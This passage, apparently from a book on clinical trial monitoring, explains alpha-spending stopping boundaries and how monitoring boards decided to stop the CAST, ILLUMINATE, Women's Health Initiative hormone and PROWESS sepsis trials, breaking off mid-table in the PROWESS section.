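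Lan and DeMets gave a function that closely reproduces the O'Brien-Fleming boundary:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(c/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The function allocates a one-sided alpha of 0.025 to false findings of benefit. Applying the same thresholds in the opposite direction gives the usual two-sided test at 5%. The constant c is about 2.24, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.0125, half of alpha.

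The formula comes from assuming that the board looks continuously and stops if the running total reaches c. If the treatment does nothing, the total moves at random, so once it has touched c, it is equally likely to be above or below c at any later time. The probability that it has touched c by time t is therefore twice the probability that it is above c at time t. The total has a standard deviation of √t, so the probability of being above c is 1 − Φ(c/√t), and doubling this gives the formula. When t is 1, the result is 0.025, as it should be.

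Suppose the first look comes halfway through, at t = 0.5. Then √t is 0.707 and c/√t is 3.17. Φ(3.17) is about 0.9992, and twice its difference from 1 is about 0.0015. This is the error the trial may use at the first look, only about 6% of the total allowed, although it has gathered half its information. The threshold is about 2.96, the value that z would exceed by chance with probability 0.0015. If the result falls short and the next look is the final one, about 0.0235 of the allowed error remains, and the final threshold is 1.97.

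These thresholds differ slightly from O'Brien and Fleming's original boundary, which for two looks is 2.80 at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end. The formula is a little stricter early on because it allows for continuous looking. With five equally spaced looks, it gives 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03. Lan and DeMets thought the earliest thresholds could be too strict and suggested capping them at about 3.5, which hardly changes the later ones. They also gave a function that resembles Pocock's boundary, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which uses 62% of the allowed error by the halfway point.

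### What still has to be fixed in advance

Alpha spending requires an estimate of the total information, and the propranolol trial shows that this estimate can determine whether a result crosses the threshold. The designers expected 628 deaths by June 1982. The 318 deaths by October 1981 were therefore an information fraction of 0.51, almost the same as in the worked example. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function would have put the threshold at about 2.96, and the observed z of 2.82 would not have crossed it. But patients died more slowly than expected, and a later estimate put the likely total at about 400. With that total, the information fraction is 0.80 and the threshold is about 2.3, which the same z would have crossed easily.

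The choice of function also affects when the trial stops. In the software manual's calculation with a function that spends alpha at a constant rate, the threshold in October 1981 is 2.54 even with 628 expected deaths, so the trial would have stopped. If nobody can predict the number of deaths well, statisticians can instead spend alpha according to the share of the planned time that has passed. They can still use the deaths to calculate the correlation between two looks, because it depends on the ratio of the deaths at those looks and not on the unknown final total.

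Changing a trial's planned size also changes its stopping threshold. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, a guide from the University of Sheffield, describes a trial of VERU-111 that planned to enrol 300 patients and hold an interim analysis after 150. The planners later cut the total to 210, so the same 150 patients represented 71% of the information instead of 50%. This loosened the threshold from a result that chance would produce less than 0.3% of the time to one that it would produce less than 1.6% of the time. Such a change is legitimate if the people who make it have not seen results by treatment arm, because anyone who has could lower the threshold for a result they already know.

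A board could also add looks when z is close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that this does little harm with either of the common spending functions, even if the board more than doubles the frequency of its meetings because it sees a strong trend. An earlier study by Proschan and colleagues found that, in the worst case, someone determined to abuse a spending function could double the error rate. But with the functions most trials use, even carefully timed looks raised the error rate no more than could plausibly happen by accident. DeMets and Lan suggest planning about two looks in the first half of the trial, to catch major problems or an unexpectedly large benefit, and two or three more at equal intervals after that.

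### When a board overrides the boundary

DeMets and Lan describe boundaries as guides rather than absolute rules, because a boundary usually covers only one outcome. They give the example of a treatment that delays the onset of AIDS by enough to cross the boundary, but with a trend toward more deaths. A board might sensibly continue such a trial to find out whether patients are better off overall. Boards also stop trials that have not reached a boundary, because of side effects or evidence from elsewhere. Boards often want to act on harm sooner than a symmetric boundary would allow, so some trials set a separate, less demanding boundary for harm.

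The statistical effect of departing from the boundary depends on the direction. If the board stops for benefit before the result reaches the threshold, it cannot claim significance. Had the propranolol board stopped in April 1981, when z was 2.34, it would have had to rely partly on the timolol trial to make its case. A board that routinely stops early and claims success anyway brings back the false positives that the boundary was meant to prevent.

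Continuing a trial after its result has crossed the boundary does not raise the type I error. In theory the trial has already shown a benefit, whatever happens later, but few doctors would believe in a treatment whose z had reached 3 midway and fallen to 1 by the end. By continuing, the board in effect sets a stricter test without saying exactly what it is. This reduces the trial's power, because an effective treatment could cross the boundary at an interim look and then miss the threshold at the end by chance.

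Lan, Lachin and Bautista (2003), in *Over‐ruling a group sequential boundary*, offer a way to limit this loss. If a board continues past a crossed boundary and gives up the claim of benefit at that look, it can recover the alpha spent there and use it later. They show that for a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the board can require a z of 1.96 at later looks. This keeps the type I error within its limit, and the trial loses very little power, though slightly more with a boundary like Pocock's. The board can therefore override the first boundary and still have a definite rule for success.

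Recovering alpha does not answer Ellenberg's objection to overriding a boundary out of mere scepticism, and it does not help the patients who remain on the worse treatment in the meantime. In the propranolol trial, those patients had been promised that the study would stop once a benefit was known, so a board that continued would have had to explain to them why it did not yet consider the benefit known.

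## Stopping for harm in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The board of the propranolol trial had to judge when a benefit was proven. In 1987 the institute behind that trial, the NHLBI, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose designers planned to test only for benefit. Within two years, the trial's board found that two of the three drugs were killing patients.

### The belief under test

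After a heart attack, the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, may contract too early. Many patients never notice these extra beats, but frequent ones are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Doctors also knew that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. They inferred that suppressing the beats with a drug would prevent sudden death.

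Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms, very well. The FDA had approved both for serious arrhythmias, and during the 1980s doctors began giving them to people with mild symptoms or none. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to the manufacturers' estimate. In an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist Maloney (1989) complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known risk of causing arrhythmias. A later philosophical paper, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, discusses Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias.

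No trial had shown that the drugs saved lives. Beta-blockers such as propranolol did save lives, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

### A run-in that favoured the drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It aimed to randomise 4,400 people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. DeMets and Friedman describe the design and the board's work in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

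Before randomisation, each patient went through a run-in, in which doctors tried one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until they found one that suppressed at least 80% of the arrhythmia. Patients who got worse or could not tolerate the drugs left the study. A computer then assigned the others either to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had gone on to randomisation, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989).

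The run-in made the trial as favorable a test of the belief as possible, because everyone in the drug arms was taking a drug that had already suppressed their extra beats. It also could have hidden deaths caused by the drugs, because every patient in the run-in took an active drug and the investigators had no placebo group to compare them with.

### The board revises a one-sided plan

The main outcome was death from arrhythmia, and the designers wanted 90% power to detect a 30% reduction. They chose a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for benefit and requires a z of 1.645 instead of 1.96. They reasoned that the trial's purpose was not to prove harm, and that no board would let a trial run until it proved harm to that standard.

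The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and disagreed with the designers' choice of significance level. Its members thought a claim of benefit should require the same evidence whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. They cut the one-sided alpha to 2.5%, which restored the threshold of 1.96 and lowered the power to about 85%. They also added a boundary for harm, symmetric with the one for benefit, and calculated both by alpha spending. They called the harm boundary advisory so that they could act before the results reached it or wait after they had.

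### Drug X and Drug Y

In January 1988, before any outcome data were available, the board decided to review results under coded labels. The members hoped this would keep them objective, and agreed they could break the code whenever they needed to.

The board saw the first results in September 1988. Three of the 576 patients on Drug X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of the 571 on Drug Y. The members did not ask which drug was which. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, and the trial was meant to evaluate long-term use, so they made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

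Those figures give a z of roughly 3.4, which DeMets and Friedman acknowledge would have crossed the advisory boundary for harm. But clinics had been slow to report deaths. Once staff had collected the missing reports, the September count became 10 against 22, a z of about 2.1, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have had to defend its decision while the evidence weakened.

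Still, the codes may have delayed the board. If Drug Y had been the placebo, the active drugs would have been preventing five out of six sudden deaths, and the board would have been right to distrust such a large early benefit. A board that knew Drug Y was the active treatment might have seen the same table as a warning and asked for the missing death reports in September instead of the following March.

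The trial's coordinating centre kept tabulating deaths every month. In late January 1989 it told NHLBI that the gap had widened, and on 13 February NHLBI saw the results with the treatments identified. The full board, which advised NHLBI independently, learned of the results in a telephone conference on 2 March, more than two weeks after the sponsor. The board then unblinded the results. It asked staff to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment labels and to search the clinics for unreported deaths.

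The results still held when the board met on 16 and 17 April, and the combined results for all three drugs had crossed the boundary for harm. Most of the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, and the board recommended stopping both drugs. It had seen only about 15% of the expected number of sudden deaths. The moricizine part of the trial continued because it had too few deaths to judge the drug and its results slightly favoured moricizine.

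The table gives the figures for encainide and flecainide combined, from the investigators' 1989 and 1991 papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| Outcome | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report** | **730 patients** | **725 patients** |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
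| **1991 report** | **755 patients** | **743 patients** |
| All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Due to other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not due to the heart | 3 | 5 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) describes the 63 and 26 as deaths, but the breakdown that DeMets and Friedman reprint includes eight people whom doctors revived after cardiac arrest, seven of them on the drugs.

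Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both arms, so a board that had relied on them for an early warning would have missed the danger.

### Telling the public

The board informed NHLBI of its recommendation the same day, and the investigators learned of it the next day. Drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden also learned of it immediately. NHLBI then told the public, and on 26 April the story made the front page of the *New York Times*. As with tolbutamide, patients telephoned doctors who knew no more than they did, because the journal article did not appear until August. The Ohio State Medical Association considered an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform doctors before releasing such news.

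Maloney reports the agencies' defence that telling doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. The trial's death rates support this defence. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that one year after randomisation, 90% of patients on the active drugs were alive, compared with 95% on placebo. That is one extra death for every 20 patients treated for a year, although many people taking the drugs outside the trial had different conditions and may have faced a different risk.

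### Moricizine and the missing placebo group

The board had noticed that deaths during the run-in seemed higher than expected. So when the trial resumed as CAST-II, with moricizine alone, the investigators changed the first two weeks to give half the patients a placebo.

In April 1991 the board, again using coded labels, saw 12 sudden deaths in one run-in group and three in the other. This time it broke the code at once and found that the 12 were on moricizine. The result had not crossed the boundary for harm, and the main part of the trial showed no clear trend, though its chance of finding a benefit was below 30%. The board voted to continue and meet again in three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, statistically significant even after adjustment for repeated looks, and the chance of finding a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board recommended stopping. After staff accounted for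 every death, the final count was 17 to 3.

Moricizine had looked slightly beneficial in the first trial, which compared only patients who had already survived their first exposure to a drug.

### Why boards accept weaker evidence of harm

The CAST board required equally strong evidence for harm and for benefit in the first trial, but used asymmetric boundaries for CAST-II. In *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) share the FDA's general preference for acting on weaker evidence of harm when a trial compares a new treatment with an established one.

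The argument for requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit is that the two mistakes have different consequences. A false finding of benefit can put a useless drug into general use, but wrongly concluding that a useless drug is harmful does little damage, because patients lose nothing when doctors abandon it. As in the Coronary Drug Project, waiting for proof of harm would also keep people on a treatment that appears to be injuring them.

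MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure, used boundaries like these because doctors had feared that beta-blockers might harm these patients. Stopping early for benefit required a z-score of 3.5, while stopping for harm required a z-score of 2.6 in the harmful direction at first, falling to 2.3 by the end.

Suppose 100 patients have died in a trial with two equal arms. If the drug has no effect, z is roughly the difference in deaths between the arms divided by 10, the square root of the total. Reaching the benefit threshold of 3.5 requires a split at least as uneven as 32 deaths on the drug and 68 on placebo. Reaching the harm threshold of 2.6 requires only 63 on the drug and 37 on placebo. At a single look, a drug with no effect would cross the benefit threshold by chance in about one in 4,300 trials and the harm threshold in about one in 215.

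### What a looser boundary costs

The main objection is that a board will sometimes abandon a good drug because of bad luck. With Pocock's threshold of 2.41 at each of five analyses, a board would wrongly find harm in about 2.5% of trials of drugs that have no effect.

The risk is much smaller for drugs that work than for drugs that do nothing. Suppose a trial has 90% power, the drug is as good as its designers hope, and the board reviews the data after one fifth of the deaths. On average z will be about 1.45 in the drug's favour, and the chance that it reaches 2.6 in the other direction is about 1 in 40,000. If the drug is only half as good as the designers hope, the chance is about 1 in 2,300.

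This protection disappears if a board reacts to every bad trend. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after heart attacks, more patients had died with the drug than without it, with a z of about 2, just past the usual threshold for significance. The board let the trial continue, and atenolol eventually reduced deaths by 15% among 16,000 patients. MERIT-HF's boundary for harm would not have stopped ISIS-1 at that early point either.

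How much proof a board needs also depends on what doctors would do without that proof. In CONSENSUS-II, the board stopped a trial of enalapril given early after a heart attack once the trial could no longer show a benefit and harm was possible. Doctors did not routinely give the drug that way, so proving harm would have done little for patients. The board of VEST, a heart failure trial, faced a harder choice, because an earlier trial had suggested that 60 mg of vesnarinone cut deaths by more than half. The board let VEST continue even after a benefit had become very unlikely, and the final count was 292 deaths at that dose against 242 on placebo. Continuing produced a clear answer, but patients kept taking the drug while the evidence against it accumulated.

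The evidence from CAST also had to persuade doctors to stop using drugs they already trusted. DeMets and Friedman argue that if the board had stopped the trial before that evidence was convincing, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs and put more patients at risk.

Some doctors later thought the trial's results had been applied too broadly. Jeremy Ruskin, a member of the board, warned in an editorial quoted by the trade publication Pink Sheet that it was "potentially dangerous" to withdraw the drugs from patients whose sustained arrhythmias they had long controlled. A more recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argues that guidelines extended the trial's warning to kinds of heart disease it had never studied. Another, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, cites reassuring results in children with congenital heart disease,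 but these come from observational studies, one of which included only 20 such children who took the drug. The dispute is about how far doctors should have generalised from the trial. A stricter stopping boundary would not have prevented it, because the finding of harm was correct for the patients in the trial.

### When the surrogate improves and patients die

Doctors had treated the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. This surrogate was attractive because a heart monitor can show within days that a drug suppresses extra beats, while measuring the drug's effect on deaths takes thousands of patients and several years.

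A surrogate can predict death without being a reliable guide to treatment. If extra beats are a sign of a damaged heart and not the cause of death, suppressing them leaves the damage in place. A drug may also cause harm that the surrogate does not measure. Maloney suggested that the CAST drugs could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation more likely when the heart was short of blood, but in 1991 the investigators did not know how the drugs had killed patients. The run-in rules out the explanation that the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats.

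The drug company Pfizer encountered the same problem with torcetrapib, which raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer hoped that raising it would prevent them. Its ILLUMINATE trial enrolled about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. Barter and colleagues (2007) found that torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%, but also raised blood pressure.

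On 2 December 2006 the trial's board advised Pfizer to stop because 82 patients had died on torcetrapib, compared with 51 in the comparison group. That difference gives a z of about 2.7, which would have crossed MERIT-HF's boundary for harm but fallen well short of the 3.5 it required for benefit. Pfizer announced the same day that it was ending the trial and all development of the drug. By the final count, 93 patients had died on torcetrapib and 59 without it. Unlike NHLBI, which had no product to lose when it accepted its board's advice in 1989, Pfizer gave up one of its most important experimental drugs.

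## The Women's Health Initiative, where harms and benefits conflicted

Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib increased deaths and gave patients no offsetting benefit. Hormone pills for women after menopause were harder to judge because they made some serious diseases more common and others less common. The NHLBI tested them in two trials within the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large research programme on the health of older women. One board monitored both trials. The first ended in 2002 on the board's unanimous advice. In late 2003 the board could not agree about the second, and in February 2004 NIH decided to stop it.

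### Hormones as prevention

Oestrogen relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took it in the 1990s, alone or with a second hormone, progestin, on the assumption that it would also reduce heart disease and dementia. In observational studies, which compare women who chose hormones with women who did not, users had 40 to 50% less heart disease. Trials had also found that hormones generally improved blood fats. Both kinds of evidence had misled doctors before. In the Coronary Drug Project, men who took their capsules regularly lived longer even when the capsules were placebos, and in CAST, the drugs improved a surrogate measure but increased deaths.

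*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported the first trial. Between 1993 and 1998, 40 American clinics enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. They assigned 8,506 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. The tablet contained progestin because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the lining of the uterus. The second trial gave oestrogen alone, or a placebo, to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In both trials the main outcome was coronary heart disease, meaning a heart attack or death from heart disease, and the main safety outcome was breast cancer. Both trials were due to end in 2005.

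### A plan for conflicting results

Before fixing the stopping rules, the trial's statisticians invented several sets of interim results and asked each board member whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be undecided. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007), written by the trial's statisticians and NHLBI officials, explains how the answers shaped the plan. The members gave most weight to heart disease and breast cancer. Fewer hip fractures would not have persuaded them to stop, because everyone already expected that benefit and proving it would not change what doctors did. The plan therefore allowed a stop for benefit only if heart disease fell.

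Each outcome had its own O'Brien-Fleming boundary for harm, which was easier to cross than the one for benefit because the participants were healthy volunteers. Breast cancer had its own 5% allowance for false alarms. The other seven outcomes, including death from causes not on the list, split another 5% among them (a Bonferroni correction), so each needed stronger evidence than breast cancer did.

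To judge these outcomes together, the planners also created a global index and fixed its contents in advance. It recorded when each woman first had any of eight events: coronary heart disease, stroke, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), breast cancer, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. The planners considered weighting the events by severity but could not settle on weights, so a hip fracture counted as much as a fatal heart attack. The index left out relief from hot flashes, which the trial was not designed to study.

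The board would consider stopping the trial for harm if the results for a disease crossed its stopping boundary and the z-score for the global index was also below −1, where negative values mean that women on hormones were doing worse. A treatment with no effect would score below −1 about 16% of the time, so such a score is weak evidence of harm, but the board could not stop the trial because of the index alone.

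The designers also expected hormones to act slowly, so they used a weighted logrank test that gave early events less weight. For heart disease, stroke and fractures, the weight rose from zero at randomisation to its full value after three years. For cancer the rise took ten years, so a breast cancer diagnosed after two years counted one fifth as much as one diagnosed after ten.

### Years of early warnings

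In August 1998 another trial, HERS, reported on the same hormone combination in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. It found no overall effect on heart disease after about four years, but more heart disease events in the first year. The WHI data showed a similar early pattern, which the weighted test could barely detect because it gave the early months almost no weight. The board asked to see unweighted results as well. Some people also proposed redefining the monitored outcomes, but the trial kept the original definitions because the proposal was based mainly on the trial's own interim data and could have raised the type I error.

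By early 2000, women on hormones in both trials were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. No single disease had crossed its boundary, although the global index had. The board recommended warning the participants, and again in 2001. The investigators told the women about the risks without giving figures, and added that the board recommended continuing the trials. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the board's own account, says the board spent several years deliberating about what to recommend.

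NHLBI officials saw the interim results and took full part in the board's meetings, and the institute refused to let members discuss their recommendations without officials present. Ellenberg, summarising the board's account, adds that NHLBI sometimes pressed the board about the direction its recommendations should take. She does not say which recommendations.

### The unanimous recommendation of 2002

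In April 2002 the statisticians carried out the tenth planned interim analysis, using data gathered up to the end of February. The table shows the results for the combined pill and the boundaries for harm at that analysis.

| Outcome | Weighted z | Unweighted z | Boundary for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −3.19 | −2.05 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | −1.23 | −2.09 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | −2.33 | −2.41 | −3.25 |
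| Pulmonary embolism | −2.17 | −3.23 | −3.25 |
| Global index | −1.62 | −2.38 | −1.00 |

Breast cancer had crossed its boundary on the official weighted test, and the global index supported a finding of overall harm. The statisticians told NHLBI's project officer, and together they prepared for a possible early stop. They then ran an extra analysis with two more months of data, in case the crossing was a chance result. The z for breast cancer weakened to −2.92 but remained past the boundary.

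The board saw both analyses on 31 May. It unanimously recommended stopping the combined-pill trial about three years early and continuing the trial of oestrogen alone. The NHLBI director attended the meeting and accepted the recommendation to stop.

The agreed rules clearly supported stopping, but this depended heavily on choices the planners had made years earlier. If breast cancer had shared its false-alarm allowance with the other diseases, its z of −3.19 would have fallen just short of the −3.25 boundary. On the unweighted test, it would not have crossed even its own, looser boundary. The choices were reasonable, since doctors already suspected that hormones caused breast cancer and cancers take years to develop. The planners also made them before the results came in, which matters more for the credibility of the decision.

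The strongest argument for stopping was about heart disease and did not depend on breast cancer. The trial was meant to test whether hormones prevented heart disease, and its designers had hoped for a 22% reduction. By 2002 the hazard ratio was 1.29, and even the widest published confidence interval, from 0.85 to 1.97, excluded a reduction that large. One argument for continuing was that 2.7% of the women in each arm had died, so the hormones did not appear to be increasing deaths overall. Three more years would also have given better estimates of the effects of long-term use and of the effects on women in their fifties, who made up a third of the trial.

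The published paper weakened the case by reporting the unweighted results, which are easier to interpret. Its 95% confidence interval for breast cancer began at 1.00, the value for no effect. Readers were told that the trial had stopped because of breast cancer, but the result they saw looked borderline. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that including the weighted analysis in the main results might have prevented these doubts.

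### Large percentages and small risks

The Writing Group reported the results as hazard ratios and as absolute differences, meaning the number of extra or avoided cases each year per 10,000 women taking the hormones.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | Difference per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
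| Pulmonary embolism | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |
| Global index | 1.15 | 19 more |

The 26% increase in breast cancer was a rise from about 30 to about 38 cases a year in every 10,000 women, which sounds less alarming than the percentage. Percentages can also mislead readers who compare diseases. The pill more than doubled the rate of pulmonary embolism but caused no more extra cases of it than of breast cancer, because pulmonary embolism is much rarer.

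A woman deciding whether to take the hormone pill for bad hot flashes might reasonably accept 19 extra events per 10,000 women a year. A health agency deciding whether to recommend it to healthy women would see that rate differently, because among a million users it means 1,900 more women each year who become seriously ill, break a hip or die. Critics complained that the percentages exaggerated the harms. Anderson and colleagues reply that the critics did not apply the same test to the benefits, where a 34% reduction in hip fractures meant only five fewer a year per 10,000 women.

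### The divided board of 2003

The trial of oestrogen alone continued without crossing a boundary. By August 2003, 144 women on oestrogen had had a stroke, compared with 106 on placebo. The z-score for stroke was −2.54, close to the boundary of −2.79. Heart disease was equally common in both arms, but women on oestrogen had had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers (87 against 118). The global index showed no overall difference, and 623 women in each arm had had at least one of its events.

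The board reviewed these results in November and December, along with an unplanned analysis of newer data, and could not agree. Some members favoured stopping the pills. Others would have continued if participants received a letter clearly explaining the stroke risk and other findings, according to NHLBI's *NIH Asks Participants in Women’s Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study* (2004). Earlier boards had settled such disagreements by majority vote, as the propranolol board did in 1981, but this board sent both options to the sponsor.

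NHLBI convened a separate committee to review the results, and on 2 February 2004 NIH decided to stop the pills. Barbara Alving, director of the WHI and acting director of NHLBI, said in remarks reposted by NATAP, a health information site, that some advisers had disagreed and that NIH had made the decision "at the top level". The board had made no single recommendation for NIH to overrule, and the results had not crossed the stopping boundary.

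NIH stopped the estrogen trial because of both harm and futility. *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee, 2004) reports that NIH considered the stroke risk unacceptable for healthy volunteers and thought another year was unlikely to show an effect on heart disease or breast cancer. Gerardo Heiss, who led one of the clinics, agreed that even a small increase in risk was unacceptable for healthy people, in a statement quoted in the UNC School of Public Health's *Women's Health Initiative investigators stop estrogen research in postmenopausal women*.

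The final results showed 12 more strokes and 6 fewer hip fractures a year per 10,000 women assigned to oestrogen. At those rates, another year would have meant about six more strokes and three fewer hip fractures among the 5,310 women in that group. Those who wanted to continue could reply that the women were entitled to accept this risk once they knew of it. The early stop also left it unclear whether oestrogen affected breast cancer risk (hazard ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.01). But more than half of the women had already stopped taking their pills, so another year would have added less information than one would expect from a trial of that size.

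### What younger women heard

Much of the later criticism concerned how doctors and the public understood the 2002 result, rather than the board's decision to stop the trial. *Newsweek* put "The end of the age of estrogen" on its cover. Hormone prescriptions fell sharply in every age group, including younger women with menopausal symptoms. Relias Media's *Results from the Cancelled WISDOM Trial* estimates that 30 to 40% of users worldwide stopped treatment.

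The trial was a poor guide for many of these women. Its participants enrolled at an average age of 63, and it tested whether hormones prevented disease in healthy women, not whether they relieved symptoms. The Writing Group concluded only that women should not start or continue the combined pill to prevent heart disease. But its paper's summary gave one set of risks for all women from 50 to 79, so readers could easily assume that a woman of 51 faced the same risks as a woman of 75. By 2004 NHLBI was stating explicitly that the oestrogen trial had not evaluated short-term treatment of symptoms, and Alving said that its findings did not apply to young women who took oestrogen after a hysterectomy.

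The publicity may still have done more good than harm. The Cancer Letter's *Since 1991, the Women’s Health Initiative has saved lives, cut costs* (2025) cites an estimate that American women gained about 145,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life, discounted for ill health) in the following decade because of the combined-pill trial. Such a total can hide losses among women who gave up a treatment that suited them.

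### Does the age at starting matter?

Researchers have since proposed that hormones are safer, and perhaps beneficial, for women who start them soon after menopause. The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* traces this "timing hypothesis" to analyses of the WHI's younger participants. Most of the women in the WHI had started long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher.

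The investigators kept following the women after treatment ended, and the later results support the hypothesis better for oestrogen alone than for the combined pill. Among women in their fifties, oestrogen alone was associated with 19 fewer global-index events a year per 10,000 women, compared with 51 more among women in their seventies. For the combined pill, the figures were 12 more and 38 more, so the younger women fared better but still had a net excess of events. Neither treatment changed the overall death rate.

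These age comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because each uses only part of the trial. In its 2004 paper, the Steering Committee tested 23 possible subgroup differences and warned that about one would look significant by chance. Without correction for the number of tests, the trends by age with oestrogen alone reached the usual significance threshold for heart attacks, deaths and the global index, but not for stroke or blood clots.

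Longer follow-up also settled some of the uncertainty about breast cancer. In the oestrogen-alone trial, 168 women assigned to oestrogen had developed it, compared with 216 on placebo, a reduction that was now statistically significant. Among women assigned to the combined pill, the rate remained 28% higher than on placebo.

### The change to FDA's warnings

After the 2002 result, oestrogen products carried a boxed warning, FDA's most serious kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. On 10 November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025), FDA's parent department, announced that the agency was beginning to remove these warnings, and blamed "more than two decades of fear and misinformation". The warning about endometrial cancer stays on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. For all hormones that act throughout the body, the new labels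 recommend starting within ten years of menopause or before age 60, according to Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025).

The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, including combined pills, and 29 companies have submitted label changes at its request. JoAnn Manson, who helped lead the WHI, told OPB that the old warning "scares everyone away", and hoped its removal would draw attention to how the findings differ by age and health. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the agency had followed the advice of an expert panel it convened in July 2025, but that some doctors thought the process was flawed.

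The trials support some parts of the change better than others. The old boxed warnings also appeared on patches and creams, although the WHI had tested only pills, and they were of little use to a woman in her early fifties seeking relief from symptoms. The case for removing the breast cancer warning is weaker for combined pills, because the excess of breast cancers that led the board to stop the trial in 2002 persisted for years after the women stopped taking them.

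## Stopping for benefit in the PROWESS sepsis trial, and exaggerated effects

When a board stops a trial because the treatment seems to work, the benefit may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist. PROWESS, a trial of a drug for severe sepsis, ended ahead of schedule in 2000 because fewer patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. Regulators approved the drug, but the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after a second large trial found no benefit.

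### The trial and its early stop

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection causes widespread inflammation and clotting. Severe sepsis, in which organs begin to fail, killed 30 to 50% of patients in the 1990s. Activated protein C, a natural protein, restrains both clotting and inflammation. The drug company Eli Lilly made a version called drotrecogin alfa (activated), which it later sold as Xigris. An earlier trial had shown that the drug lowered blood markers of clotting and inflammation, but these were only surrogates for survival.

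*Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of PROWESS. Doctors at 164 centres in 11 countries gave patients a four-day infusion of activated protein C or a placebo, and the main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Lilly planned to enrol 2,280 patients, with interim analyses after 760 and 1,520. The trial used O'Brien-Fleming-type alpha spending, which makes early stopping hard.

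The difference in deaths crossed the boundary at the second analysis, and enrolment stopped. By then 1,690 patients had received an infusion. Among those on the drug, 210 of 850 (24.7%) had died, compared with 259 of 840 (30.8%) on placebo. At that rate, treating 16 patients would save one life. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

These figures give a z of about 2.8. The usual spending function would have set a threshold of about 2.5 at the second analysis, so the evidence was strong by normal monitoring standards.

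### Changes halfway through

In June 1999, about halfway through the trial, Lilly changed the entry rules to exclude more patients who were likely to die of something other than sepsis. Two months later it changed how it manufactured the drug. FDA's *Clinical Review* found that nearly all of the benefit came after the change in the entry rules.

| Deaths within 28 days | Drug | Placebo |
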